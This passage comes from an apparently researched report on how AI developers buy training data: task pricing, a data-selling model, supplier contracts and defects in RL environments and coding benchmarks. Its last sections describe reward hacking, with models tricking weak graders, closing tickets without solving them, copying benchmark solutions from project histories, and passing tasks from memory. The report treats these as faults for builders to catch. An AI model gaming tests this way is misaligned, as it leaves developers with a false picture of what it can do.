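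Besides arguing that good tasks are needed, Erdil and colleagues predict that spending per task on data and computation will rise in proportion to each other. This does not follow from their comparison with a Ferrari, which needs decent tyres, but whose tyres need not double in price whenever the engine does. Once a grader is fair and hard to trick, another $2,000 of work may not improve it much. Suppliers would also need time to find and train enough people to do such work, while a developer with the money can expand its computing power more easily.

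The cost of computation affects only the most a developer would pay for a task, and the actual price also depends on competition. With enough competition, a task worth $5,000 to a developer could sell for $500. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell RL environments, and think Anthropic probably wants many suppliers to push down the price of some types of environment. They add that investors in these companies can end up subsidising the buyers.

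Mechanize sells expensive, carefully made tasks, so it had a commercial interest in the argument. In the essay, it predicts that suppliers that employ experts full-time, as it does, will succeed, and it ends by appealing to software engineers to join the company. The argument could still be right, but a supplier of cheap tasks would probably have chosen different numbers.

### The forecast and 2026 prices

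Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, developers would probably spend a few thousand dollars per task on their most important models. Barber and Denain conducted their interviews less than halfway through that year, when the usual price range ended at $2,000. A typical price of several thousand dollars would have required a steep rise by August.

Mercor's figures suggest that no such rise took place for large orders. At $3,000 per task, the 50,000 tasks a month that Foody mentioned would cost a developer $150 million a month. In the first half of 2026, Mercor took in about $102 million a month from all its customers. Unless Foody was describing orders much larger than any the company had received, the average price must have been well below $3,000.

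The forecast may still have been right about the hardest tasks. Mercor could hardly sell its longest tasks, which take an expert up to a month, for $2,000. If a Mechanize engineer costs $200,000 a year, a week's work on one task costs about $4,000, so Mechanize must either charge more than the usual range or sell its tasks more than once.

Erdil and colleagues also expected developers to turn away from cheap tasks made by large numbers of low-paid contractors. Mercor relies on a large network of contractors, and its revenue grew rapidly in 2026. This growth does not show that developers still want the cheapest work, because many of Mercor's contractors are well-paid professionals.

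Google's interest in Mechanize is better evidence that quality is valuable. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, relayed a report by Business Insider in August that the two companies were discussing a deal worth over $1.5 billion. Investors had valued Mechanize at $500 million in April, according to ifeng. Under the proposed terms, Mechanize would keep its technology, Google would get a non-exclusive right to use it, and some of Mechanize's staff would help Google test and develop its models. 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported that by September Google had completed the deal and Tamay Besiroglu, one of the essay's three authors, was working at Google DeepMind.

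The size of the deal is weak evidence of the price of a task. At $2,000 each, $1.5 billion would buy 750,000 tasks, and 35 people each making one a week would need about 400 years to produce them. Google was presumably paying for people who know how to make good tasks. Once those people work at Google, they can see how its models perform, which they could not see as outside suppliers.

### A model of selling data to a better-informed buyer

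Economists have long studied sellers who do not know what their product is worth to each customer. One common solution is to offer a menu of versions at different prices. An airline that sells cheap seats with restrictions and expensive flexible ones doesn't have to ask who is travelling on business, because most business travellers will choose the flexible seats. A data supplier could similarly offer a small dataset for developers that need little help and a larger one for those that need more.

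*Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024; revised November 2026) shows why this may not work. In the paper's model, a single seller offers data to buyers who already have some of their own. The seller knows how common each type of buyer is, but not which type it is dealing with. Each buyer knows how often its current model makes mistakes and can combine the new data with its own in any way it likes.

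Their example is a classifier that checks an AI system's responses and blocks harmful ones. Half of the responses are safe and half are harmful. Buyer A's classifier wrongly blocks 20% of the safe responses and misses 40% of the harmful ones, while Buyer B's wrongly blocks 16% and misses 44%. Both classifiers are right 70% of the time. Buyer C's classifier makes more mistakes. Of the potential buyers, 2.5% are like A, 37.5% are like B and 60% are like C.

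Prices use the same scale as accuracy, so a price of 0.30 equals the value of 30 percentage points of accuracy. If buyers could use new data only as the seller recommended, the most profitable menu would be:

| Version | Wrongly blocked responses it corrects | Missed harmful responses it corrects | Price | Who buys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's version | 20% | 40% | 0.10 | A |
| B's version | 55% | 100% | 0.26 | B |
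| Complete data | 100% | 100% | 0.35 | C |

The seller's average revenue per potential buyer is 0.025 × 0.10 + 0.375 × 0.26 + 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.31. A has no reason to buy B's version, because it is worth 0.255 to A and its price is 0.26. It would correct 55% of A's wrongly blocked responses, which make up 10% of all cases, and all of A's missed harmful responses, which make up another 20%.

But A can do better by changing how it uses its own classifier, which Huang and colleagues call retuning. Suppose A buys B's version and sets its classifier to allow every response. The classifier alone is then right only 50% of the time, but all its mistakes are missed harmful responses, and the new data corrects all of them. A gets perfect accuracy for 0.26, which leaves it with 0.74 after paying, compared with 0.70 if it buys the version meant for A.

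The trick works because B's version identifies every harmful response, so any response it does not identify must be safe. By using it differently, a buyer can get the full benefit from data the seller discounted as incomplete. C can do the same and save 0.09. If the seller left the menu unchanged, all three types would choose B's version, and average revenue would fall to 0.26.

The seller's best response is to stop offering different versions and sell the complete data to everyone for 0.30. This is the most that A and B will pay, since each makes mistakes in 30% of cases. Average revenue is then 0.30, compared with 0.21 at a price of 0.35, when only C would buy.

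In this example, retuning costs the seller about 3% of its revenue. Not knowing each buyer's type costs it more, because a seller that could see every classifier's mistakes could charge A and B 0.30 and C at least 0.35, earning an average of at least 0.33.

### When a single price is best

Huang and colleagues also prove a more general result for classifiers that sort cases into two equally common groups. Let α be the share of all cases in which a buyer's classifier raises a false alarm, and β the share in which it misses something. Let f(α, β) describe how common buyers with those error rates are. One posted price for the complete dataset brings in the most revenue if, for all possible error rates,

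3f + α(∂f/∂α) + β(∂f/∂β) ≥ 0.

The condition is roughly that buyers with high error rates are not too much rarer than buyers with low ones. If both error rates are 1% higher, the density of buyers with those rates can be at most about 3% lower. The condition is easily met in a market where every combination of error rates is equally common, but it can fail if most buyers already have excellent models and only a few have poor ones.

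The seller chooses the price that maximizes revenue, which is the price multiplied by the share of buyers who make enough mistakes to pay it. If all combinations of errors are equally common, the share who would buy at price p is 1 − 4p², so revenue is p − 4p³. The best price is about 0.29, which two-thirds of buyers accept, and average revenue is about 0.19. The other third have classifiers that are already too good for the data to be worth the price.

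The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a single price can sometimes be best even when the condition fails. For ordinary products, the same condition would not guarantee that a single price is best. A company selling two products can sometimes earn more from a complicated menu, because a customer who buys only one cannot turn it into the other. A buyer of data can sometimes do something similar to that conversion by retuning its model. Huang and colleagues extend the result to classifiers with more than two categories, provided that the buyers' own datasets share the same correct labels and differ only in how errors entered them.

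The result matters to suppliers that want to charge according to intended use. Suppose a supplier offers 200 tasks at $500 each for use as a test or $2,000 each for training. The files are the same, so a developer that wants to train on them can ask for the test price. The supplier could make the test version less useful for training, but the developer might find a way around that. To enforce the price difference, the supplier would need to know what the developer does with the tasks after delivery.

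### Training data and credit reports

An earlier model by Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2018) reaches a different conclusion because its buyers know different things when they buy. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a lender. A lender that buys a credit report wants to know about one applicant and already has a view of the risk. A lender that buys past loan records wants to improve its predictions about future applicants. It knows the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, but not what it will think of the next applicant.

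A lender that buys a credit report cannot retune a prediction it has already made, so the seller has more room to offer different versions. Suppose two lenders are considering the same borrower. One thinks the chance of default is 40% and would approve the loan, while the other thinks it is 60% and would refuse. Each has a 40% chance of being wrong, so a complete report is worth the same to both. Now suppose a partial report identifies half of the borrowers who will default and never flags one who will repay. It reduces the first lender's chance of a mistake from 40% to 20%, but the second lender's only to 30%. The seller can therefore use the partial report to separate two customers who would pay the same for the complete one. In the version of the model with two possible outcomes, the seller's best menu contains the complete report and at most one partial report.

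Buying training data is like buying loan records, because the developer wants to improve a model before using it on new cases. Buying a test can be more like buying a credit report. A developer deciding whether to release a model already has an opinion about whether it is good enough, and buys the test to check that opinion. This suggests that a menu could work for tests even where a single price is better for training data. But a supplier that does not know the intended use cannot tell whether it is selling training data or a test.

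### Where the assumptions fail

Huang and colleagues assume a single seller, but this trade has more than one. Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues (2026) show in *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* that competition can make prices unstable. Unlike most goods, data can be sold to one customer without leaving less for the next, so a supplier can always cut its price to win more buyers.

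In a small version of their example, four buyers have $1 each and a fifth has $4. The four value a full copy of dataset 1 four times as much as one of dataset 2, while the fifth wants only dataset 1. Buyers can also purchase part of a dataset. At first, dataset 1 costs $4 and dataset 2 costs $1, and everyone spends their money on dataset 1. The seller of dataset 2 cuts its price slightly and wins the four small buyers. The seller of dataset 1 then cuts its price and wins them back. After several rounds, dataset 1 costs less than $2, and its seller can earn more by returning to $4 and relying mainly on the fifth buyer. The seller of dataset 2 can then raise its price too, and the cycle repeats.

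In a larger version of this market, whatever prices the two sellers choose, at least one could raise its revenue by more than 36% by changing its price. This is a worst case, and in simulations based on real data about news and share prices, the sellers always reached stable prices. Prices can therefore settle under competition, but a supplier cannot assume that the best price for a single seller will still be best once rivals respond.

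The assumption that data costs nothing to supply is roughly true of a finished dataset that a supplier sells again and again, but not of tasks made to order. Suppose that serving each buyer in the three-buyer example costs 0.25. At a price of 0.30, the seller makes a profit of 0.05 per potential buyer. At 0.35, it sells only to C but makes 0.06 per potential buyer. The seller now makes more by not selling to A and B, even though both are willing to pay more than the data costs to make.

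The model also covers only classification, where each case has a correct answer and complete data removes every mistake. No such dataset exists for writing contracts or maintaining software. A supplier can sell a developer 5,000 more contract tasks, but neither side can say what share of the AI model's remaining mistakes they would remove. The conclusion that a supplier should sell only the complete dataset therefore does not directly apply to most RL tasks. The underlying problem remains, because developers can still use cheap data in ways the supplier did not intend.

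The model leaves out exclusive sales as well. It assumes that each buyer cares only about its own accuracy, not about what its competitors buy. In the real market, developers pay four or five times as much to keep data from their competitors, which makes exclusivity one of the largest known influences on price. The model also assumes a large group of buyers whose needs follow a known pattern. A supplier that negotiates separately with two customers has no such pattern to work from.

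Finally, Huang and colleagues assume that the buyer knows what the data is worth before paying. But many researchers are still unsure what data they need, and seanzcai reports that they sometimes ask for records of real work and receive tasks that contractors have invented. A developer may therefore have to guess what a task is worth, even though it knows more about its own model than its supplier does.

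## Ordering preference data: what the contract says and what feedback the supplier gets

Unlike a company that builds RL environments, a supplier of preference data knows roughly how good the developer's current model is, because its contractors compare answers from that model. Developers usually use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, but the supplier may not know whether they have other uses for the data or whether the data is helping.

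Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical order in detail from the buyer's side. Lambert commissioned human-made data while working at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

### Six weeks from first batch to last

Lambert's example costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a delivery every week. Larger contracts can look quite different.

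Finding a supplier depends partly on connections. Suppliers often have more work than they can staff, so they favour customers with large budgets or well-known names. They often discount the first batches to win later orders. A developer that wants mathematics or programming data has to book weeks ahead.

The two sides settle the contract before they agree on detailed instructions, so the supplier commits to the work without knowing exactly what its contractors will have to do.

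The developer uses the first weeks for calibration, narrowing down what it wants, and expects to discard more of these batches than of later ones. If every batch costs the same, each costs about $83,000, and a developer that discards half of the first two loses a sixth of its order. By the fourth or fifth week, the developer hopes to see the data improving the model.

Suppliers want to hear how their data is performing while they can still make changes. According to Lambert, a developer takes a long time to find out if it cannot put new data straight into a working training process. Until then, the supplier hears nothing because the developer doesn't know yet, not because it is keeping the results secret.

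In a six-week order with weekly batches, a delay in feedback reduces the number of batches the supplier can improve. If the developer needs one week to train on a batch and test the result, it can report on the first batch at the end of week two, and the supplier can improve the last four. If the developer needs three weeks, the supplier can improve only the last two. If the developer needs five weeks, the report comes with the final delivery, too late to improve any of them.

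A team buying preference data for the first time may see no improvement in its own tests, but it has to keep collecting comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers probably waste millions of dollars on data that never contributes to a finished model.

### What the instructions reveal

A developer can keep its training plans secret, but it has to tell contractors which answers to prefer. In *Lecture 8*, a set of slides from 2026, Lambert calls these instructions "the spec that actually shapes the labels". Outsiders normally don't see them, but in 2022 OpenAI published the instructions it wrote for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They explain over several pages how to rank answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI later deleted the document, but Lambert recovered a copy.

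A supplier can infer a lot from such instructions. If contractors have to prefer a brief correct answer to a long one, the developer probably thinks its model is too wordy. If they have to mark down refusals of harmless medical questions, the model presumably refuses too often, and the supplier can hire nurses who know what patients ask. A rival could learn the same things, so the developer has a reason to keep the instructions confidential.

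Suppliers can learn less from the instructions about how the comparisons will be used. In Anthropic's early work on Claude, contractors used an eight-point scale to show how much better one answer was than the other, but the reward model was trained only on which answer they preferred. Suppose contractors spend an extra minute on each comparison deciding between "better" and "much better". At $60 an hour, that costs $10,000 over 10,000 comparisons, which is wasted if the developer ignores the difference.

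The intended use matters even more when both answers are wrong. The contractor should still choose the less wrong one, because a reward model can learn from the difference. But if the developer later trains a model to imitate the winning answers, the model will learn their mistakes. A supplier that expected this could ask contractors to correct the winning answers. If the developer were choosing which of two finished models to release, the supplier would need prompts that resemble what users ask, instead of prompts chosen to expose one model's weaknesses.

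Contractors also have habits that the instructions don't mention, such as favouring long answers or answers that flatter the user. Lambert notes that a developer often doesn't think to cover flattery in its criteria, and that length and formatting are easier to correct during training. A supplier that doesn't know what the developer will correct may spend its effort on habits the developer would have corrected anyway.

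### Why comparisons go out of date

Preference data works best when the answers being compared come from the model in training or a closely related one. Lambert calls such data "on-policy", a term from reinforcement learning. Models differ in how they write and in the mistakes they make, so comparisons of one model's answers may not teach a reward model how to judge another's.

Suppose a model invents a legal citation in 20% of its answers. If it writes two independent answers to each question, 32% of pairs will contain one answer with an invented citation and one without. Contractors will often choose between answers on that basis, and the reward model will learn to penalise invented citations. If training then reduces the rate to 1%, only about 2% of new pairs will differ in this way, and contractors will mostly be judging something else, such as whether the answer considers the other side's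 argument. The old comparisons may contain little about that, so developers collect preference data repeatedly. Meta did so in 14 stages for its Llama 2 model.

A supplier of preference data can't easily build up stock for future customers. Developers pay four or five times as much for RL tasks when they are exclusive. Exclusivity is presumably worth less for preference data, because a rival gains less from comparisons of outputs from someone else's model, though it could still learn what that model gets wrong.

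Suppliers plan their contractors' work weeks or months ahead, so a developer whose new model is late can't always postpone the order. The developer may have to collect comparisons of the old model's responses, even though they will soon be out of date. A supplier that knew the developer's schedule could plan around the delay.

A supplier may know little about the timing of its customers' projects. In August 2025, Appen (2025) told investors that it had "limited visibility" on when large language-model projects would resume. In April 2026, Appen (2026) reported that a generative AI project worth more than $10 million was running at reduced volume because of "customer engineering efforts". It expected the volume to increase later in the year. Appen did not say what kind of data the project involved, but a supplier of preference data could face a similar interruption.

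Worked examples do not have to match the way the model currently writes, so a supplier can make them without access to the model. Delivering them a month late also does less harm than delivering preference data late.

### Who pays when the instructions are vague

Suppose a contractor earns $60 an hour and takes half an hour to compare two answers. Each comparison costs the supplier $30, and the supplier charges the developer $40. After two weeks, the developer realises its instructions were too vague and asks contractors to check every factual claim, which doubles the time each comparison takes. Who pays for the extra time depends on the form of payment.

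| Form of payment | What happens when the time doubles | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Per task | The supplier loses $20 per comparison until it negotiates a new price | Supplier, or contractors if it pays them by the piece |
| Per accepted task | The supplier has the same loss and also earns nothing from rejected work | Supplier |
| Per hour, plus a one-third fee | The developer's cost per comparison rises from $40 to $80 | Developer |
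| Fixed fee for the whole order | The supplier has to finish the order for the original amount | Supplier |

Payment per accepted task can hurt the supplier even if the instructions never change. If the developer rejects a quarter of the comparisons, the supplier receives an average of $30 for each one made at the original price, which covers the contractors' wages but leaves nothing for recruitment or checking. The supplier could not have avoided the rejections if the instructions did not explain what makes a comparison acceptable.

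In a guide for customers, Mercor recommends paying by the hour, at least at first, because it expects instructions to change within a month and a new price per task can take weeks to work out. It also warns that contractors paid by the task rush and choose the easiest items, so the dataset has too few difficult ones. A supplier paid by the task has a reason to use the cheapest labour, check as little as possible and hide how it did the work. With hourly pay it has less to hide, so the developer can learn more about how it makes the data.

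Mercor has a financial interest in this advice because it takes a fixed percentage of what contractors earn. With a one-third fee, it would make $20 from an hour of work at $60 and $40 at $120. The guide acknowledges that suppliers may therefore recommend overqualified people, and that contractors have no incentive to work quickly. It suggests remedies such as bonuses for completed tasks or a limit on paid time, but these can bring back the problems of paying by the task. A time limit, for example, gives contractors a reason to avoid complex questions.

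Hourly pay also gives the supplier less reason to ask about the intended use, because it is paid for every hour even if the comparisons turn out to be useless. A supplier paid per accepted task has more to gain from asking, although the answer may not help if the developer's inspectors and researchers have different priorities.

Mercor claims in its guide that many leading developers have adopted hourly pay, while Foody said in mid-2026 that Mercor's customers most commonly paid by the task. The two statements may be about different products, since Foody was talking about RL, where a developer can run a finished task and see whether the grader works. It is harder to check a judgment about which of two answers is kinder. Fixed fees seem to be rare. In its main data business, the American supplier Innodata records revenue mainly by the quantity delivered or the resources used, and income from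 fixed-fee contracts is not significant.

### What the contract lets the supplier learn

Most contracts for AI data are private, but publicly listed companies have to describe some of their terms. TELUS Digital, another large supplier, was listed separately until its parent company took full ownership in October 2025, according to Torys' *TELUS acquires full ownership of TELUS Digital* (2025). Innodata and Appen still report to investors. Innodata's *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026) describes the usual structure, in which a master agreement sets the general terms and a statement of work sets the scope, price and duration of each project.

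Appen's *Master Services Agreement* (2021) is a complete example of the first document. It is the supplier's standard form, but a large developer can presumably negotiate different terms.

**Acceptance.** Appen's customer has five business days to review work that needs its approval, and must explain in reasonable detail why it wants any changes. Appen therefore gets some feedback when the work is visibly bad. The customer can notice careless judgments in five days, but can seldom find out whether the data improves a model. If the customer does not respond, the delivery counts as accepted and Appen gets no feedback. "Productive use" also counts as acceptance. That probably includes training a model on the data, but Appen would have no way of knowing this had happened.

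**Replacement and refunds.** Appen promises that its work will meet generally accepted industry standards. If the customer reports a problem within 90 days, Appen redoes the work or, if it can't, refunds the fee. It does not promise that the data will suit any particular purpose. American law can imply such a promise when a seller of goods knows what the buyer wants them for, but Appen's agreement excludes it. A customer that reveals the intended use may get better data, but it gets no extra legal protection unless the statement of work provides it. Appen also limits its total liability under an order to what the customer has paid for that order in the past year. If bad comparisons spoiled a $5 million training run, the customer could recover at most $500,000 under a $500,000 order.

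A customer that wants to change an order has to send a written request, and Appen then estimates the new price and schedule. Appen continues with the original work until both sides agree. In a six-week order, a week of negotiation can be long enough for Appen to produce a whole batch that the customer no longer wants. But the request is useful to the supplier because it shows what the customer thinks is missing.

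Appen's agreement allows the customer to explain its plans in confidence. Appen can share those plans only with people, including contractors, who need them and have signed similar promises. But it can also work for the customer's direct competitors. When Appen licenses data to a customer instead of transferring ownership, it owns any feedback on how that data performs and can use it without restriction. If a developer reported that comparisons on contract law helped and those on tax did not, Appen could use that information on a rival's order, unless the confidentiality clause prevented it. A cautious developer might withhold feedback because of this risk.

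The agreement lets the customer leave if a direct competitor takes control of Appen, the supplier. Elsewhere, it defines control as owning more than half of a company, so buying 49%, as Meta did with Scale AI, might not give the customer the right to leave. Even if the customer could leave, Appen would already know what the customer had told it.

Appen's statement of work specifies whether Appen or the customer owns the data. If it is unclear, Appen does. Even when the customer owns the data, Appen's standard terms allow Appen to use, distribute and adapt it, so a developer that wants exclusivity has to negotiate for it. Innodata's customers generally own what it makes specifically for them, while Innodata keeps its general methods and reuses them for others. Buyers' terms can be stricter. Microsoft's general agreement for suppliers (2024) counts data, ideas and know-how that a supplier collects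 during the work as "Microsoft Materials". Such terms could leave a supplier less free to apply what it learns from one order to the next.

Lambert reports that default contract terms often prohibit the buyer from releasing the data openly. This mainly affects developers of open models, but also leaves other suppliers with few professional examples to study. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose developer had released all its human preference data along with the collection methods. Restrictions can also apply to the supplier, as when OpenAI paid Epoch AI to make the mathematics test FrontierMath.

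**Termination.** Innodata's customers can generally end their agreements with 30 to 90 days' notice, sometimes less for individual projects, and have no obligation to order again. Appen's standard agreement allows termination only for reasons such as a serious breach or insolvency, but its largest customers evidently have other terms. On 20 January 2024, Google notified Appen that it would end all its projects with Appen by 19 March. Appen's *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024) put its 2023 revenue from Google at $82.8 million and stated that Appen had "no prior knowledge" of the decision. Google cited only a strategic review, so Appen could not tell from this whether better data would have saved the contract. Three weeks later, Appen's *Update on cost management* (2024) announced further measures to limit the damage.

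A supplier could ask for a clause requiring the developer to disclose how the data will be used or to report test results, but few are in a strong position to insist. For example, one customer accounted for about 58% of Innodata's revenue in 2025, up from 48% in 2024. Innodata warns investors that major customers may demand new terms as a condition of further business.

### Trial orders, competing suppliers and shared staff

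A trial order lets a developer judge a supplier without saying much about the developer's own plans. Innodata reports that its first projects for a customer often cover a single dataset or test and then expand. The supplier learns whether the customer was satisfied, but not necessarily what the customer will do next. In April 2026, Appen reported completing a robotics trial to a high standard, but described full production only as an opportunity.

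Trials are also less informative for the developer than they seem, because a supplier can assign its ten best contractors to a trial of 200 comparisons but may need hundreds of people for an order of 20,000. In the 2026 conference talk published by AI Engineer, Sean Cai said that developers require their teams to use 20 to 30 suppliers because they doubt that any one of them can maintain quality at scale. This number is probably rough, since Cai also said in the talk that each developer spends $10–15 billion a year on traditional data labelling, which matches or exceeds others' estimates for the whole market. But 20 to 30 suppliers for all kinds of data is plausible, because Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic uses more than a dozen for RL environments alone.

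Using several suppliers can help a developer distinguish careless work from vague instructions. Suppose it gives the same 500 pairs of answers to three suppliers. If two of them agree on 85% of pairs but the third agrees with each of them on only 60%, the third has probably been careless. If no two agree on more than 60%, which is little better than the 50% expected from random choices, the instructions are probably unclear. At $40 per comparison, this check costs $60,000 instead of $20,000, so it makes sense only for a sample.

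The suppliers benefit less. Each sees only a small part of what the developer is buying, which makes the overall purpose harder to guess. The developer can also give its next order to whichever supplier did best.

Access to the model helps more, and suppliers of preference data usually have it already. They can test prompts on the model before contractors start work. If its two answers to a prompt are almost identical, the choice between them will be mostly noise, and the supplier can drop the prompt. However, the model may be an intermediate version that the developer is about to change, and using it does not show the supplier what the developer wants the next version to do.

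Staff on both sides can fill in some of what the contract leaves out. Appen's agreement requires each side to appoint a project manager. Innodata sends teams of senior employees to find out what potential customers want, and develops some new services with customers. It tells investors that working with leading developers gives it "early exposure to emerging model capabilities", which it uses to improve its own software products. If this description is accurate, a supplier can learn a lot about a developer's models without a formal disclosure, though a company has reason to make such access sound valuable in an annual report.

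Suppliers can also hire people who have worked for their competitors. In the first four months of 2026, Appen recruited more than ten people from the AI industry, including some from Mercor, Scale AI and Turing. Recruits from those companies presumably know what their former employers' customers tend to order and how those customers judge it, even if they have to keep project details confidential.

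### Sharing revenue

The contract could also leave part of the price to be set later, when the developer knows how useful the data was. The developer could pay a small amount on delivery and more if the comparisons improved its model. The supplier would not need to predict the use, and would have a strong incentive to make good data.

Public agreements rarely share revenue with the people who created the data. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 publicly disclosed data deals and found only six that mentioned doing so. They found a public dollar figure for only one of those six, which was $2,500. The amount paid was not public in 57 of the 73 deals. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is worth roughly $250 million over five years, but the payment has no publicly known link to how much OpenAI uses the material.

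These deals mostly cover existing news articles, images, academic work and material from users of online platforms. A contractor who compares answers for an hourly wage is in a different position from a novelist or photographer whose work a developer wants to license, so the study is weak evidence about private contracts for preference data. Still, neither Appen's standard agreement nor Mercor's guide provides for a share of the developer's revenue.

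Measuring that share would be difficult. If a developer buys comparisons from 25 suppliers and its model improves, the developer cannot tell from the overall result how much each supplier contributed. Ablations could show this, but testing all 25 suppliers would require 25 more training runs. The supplier would also have to trust the developer's account of the result, because only the developer could see it.

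Jia and colleagues propose making such payments easier by testing samples of data on small models and recording how developers use each dataset. They acknowledge several unsolved problems. Developers would need to describe what their models lack clearly enough for suppliers to provide it, and suppliers would need to describe their data without giving away its value. Developers might also be unwilling to reveal how they train their models, which would leave suppliers unable to check whether they had received their share.

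## Faulty environments and tasks: which defects come from not knowing the use

Suppliers of RL environments can make more kinds of mistakes than suppliers of preference data, because an environment is working software that a model may use thousands of times. Copies of websites often draw complaints. A researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that builders let an AI model write the code and barely check it.

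A website copy that keeps crashing is useless for any purpose, so its builder didn't need to know the intended use to avoid the fault. Secrecy is more likely to cause mistakes about which parts of the copy matter most, because a builder can hardly judge that without knowing what the copy is for.

### What a broken environment teaches

In RL, a model produces its own training data by acting in the environment, so a fault in the environment can affect what the model learns. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* (2026) lists the faults often seen by Auriel Wright, who has worked on RL for Google's Gemini models. She wrote it as a guest post for the newsletter Latent Space, and it is meant for anyone who builds environments, including start-ups that train their own models.

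| Fault | Example | What the model may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | A mock sales database returns old records after the model has changed them | To avoid the correct procedure |
| A grader that is easy to trick | The grader checks only whether a program passes its tests | To write the expected outputs into the program |
| False resolution | The grader rewards closing a support ticket | To close tickets without solving the problem |
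| Silent timeouts | A slow request returns a default value instead of an error | Never to retry a request |
| Incomplete resets | Changes from one attempt remain in the next | To repeat or avoid actions that had no effect on the score |
| Coarse scoring | Excellent and mediocre answers get the same score | Nothing about the difference between them |
| Data that is too clean | Customer records have no typing errors or missing fields | Nothing about handling messy records |
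| Wrong tools | The environment has a button that the real product lacks | To rely on a shortcut that it won't have |

In Wright's example of stale data, an AI sales agent uses a database that returns records several minutes old when many attempts run at once. The agent moves a deal to the next stage and checks the record before sending a contract. The record still shows the old stage, so the agent reasonably concludes that the change failed and repeats it. The deal is now one stage too far along, and the grader marks the attempt as a failure. In another attempt, the agent ignores the database and sends the customer a friendly marketing email, which earns partial credit.

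Suppose a completed deal scores 1 and an email scores 0.4. If the correct procedure requires ten database checks, and each has a 10% chance of returning an old record, only 35% of correct attempts avoid the bug. Correct attempts therefore average 0.35, less than an email scores, so training moves the model towards emails. In Wright's words, it learns: "When in doubt, send nurture emails and avoid the pipeline." If only 5% of checks returned old records, correct attempts would average 0.60, and the model would still learn the right procedure, though more slowly.

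Wright's rule of thumb, for which she gives no data, is that if the environment fails more than 5% of the time, the developer should fix it before blaming the model. A 5% failure rate is quite high for RL, since about a third of groups of eight attempts, and 96% of groups of 64, would include at least one spoiled attempt. Random crashes mostly waste computation, but a rarer fault can do more harm if it mainly affects attempts that follow the correct procedure. Wright therefore wants a broken environment to stop with an error, so that the developer can exclude the attempt from training.

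To apply the rule, someone has to work out which failures the environment caused. In *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell*, Wright recommends reading the full record of an attempt and asking whether a person could have solved the task with the same information. She usually takes about 90 minutes to read ten records. At that speed, checking ten attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would take 1,500 hours, so a developer can realistically check only a sample.

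Wright's Latent Space post lists a grader that the model can trick as an environment fault, while Wright's guide to reading attempts calls it a training problem. The distinction hardly matters to a developer that built the environment itself, but if the developer bought it, the classification may decide whether the supplier has to repair the grader for free.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding tests

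Developers don't publish failure rates for the tasks they buy. The closest public evidence comes from OpenAI's audits of two well-known coding tests. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 tasks, each based on a past change to an open-source program. OpenAI selected them in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three engineers had independently reviewed each candidate.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 of these tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests were so narrow that they rejected many correct solutions. In another 26, the tests required something the instructions did not mention. The remaining seven had other problems.

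In one task, the model had to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in a program about the kind of data it expects. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, but the instructions never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that named the function differently failed. In another task, the instructions described only one problem, but the tests came from a code change that had fixed three problems.

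The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole test, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, and a faulty grader can make a model fail. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16% of the full set would be faulty. The true share is probably higher, since this method would miss tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the test was broken and withdrew its recommendation. According to the software company Tessl, researchers at Scale AI created SWE-Bench Pro, so even one of the best-known suppliers had trouble making reliable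 tasks.

Broken tasks do not always lower a model's score. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks were broken, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete solutions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

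Models can also pass an unfair task from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instructions did not explicitly mention, but the model's reasoning showed that it remembered when the real program had added the parameter. Using such a task for RL would reward the model for remembering a particular program.

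These audits are useful for judging the effect of secrecy because the people who built the benchmarks knew what they were for. OpenAI, which selected the SWE-bench Verified tasks partly for its own use, attributes many of the faults to the origin of the material. The original programmers wrote their tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and did not expect anyone to use them to grade AI models. But the people who later turned this work into tasks knew how it would be used, and three reviewers per task still missed many faults.

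Knowing what a task is for is not enough to make it sound. The audits don't show how common faults are in tasks that suppliers make to order. Such tasks may have fewer mismatches between instructions and tests, because one person can write both. But a supplier working to a deadline may not have time for three reviewers to check each task.

### Faults that knowing the use would prevent

The clearest example of a defect that comes from not knowing the use is the wrong level of difficulty, because a supplier can't adjust its tasks to a model it has never tried. Another is the wrong set of tools. A supplier might build a customer-service environment in which the model can issue refunds, when the developer's product only lets the model ask a person to approve them. The supplier may have followed the order exactly, but a list of the product's tools would have prevented the fault without revealing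 much about the developer's model.

The same is true of the number of attempts that will run at once. A supplier that tests its sales database with one attempt at a time may never see the stale records in Wright's example. Telling the supplier to expect 2,000 simultaneous attempts would reveal little. A careful supplier could also test under heavy load without being asked, so the bug would come partly from poor engineering and partly from missing information.

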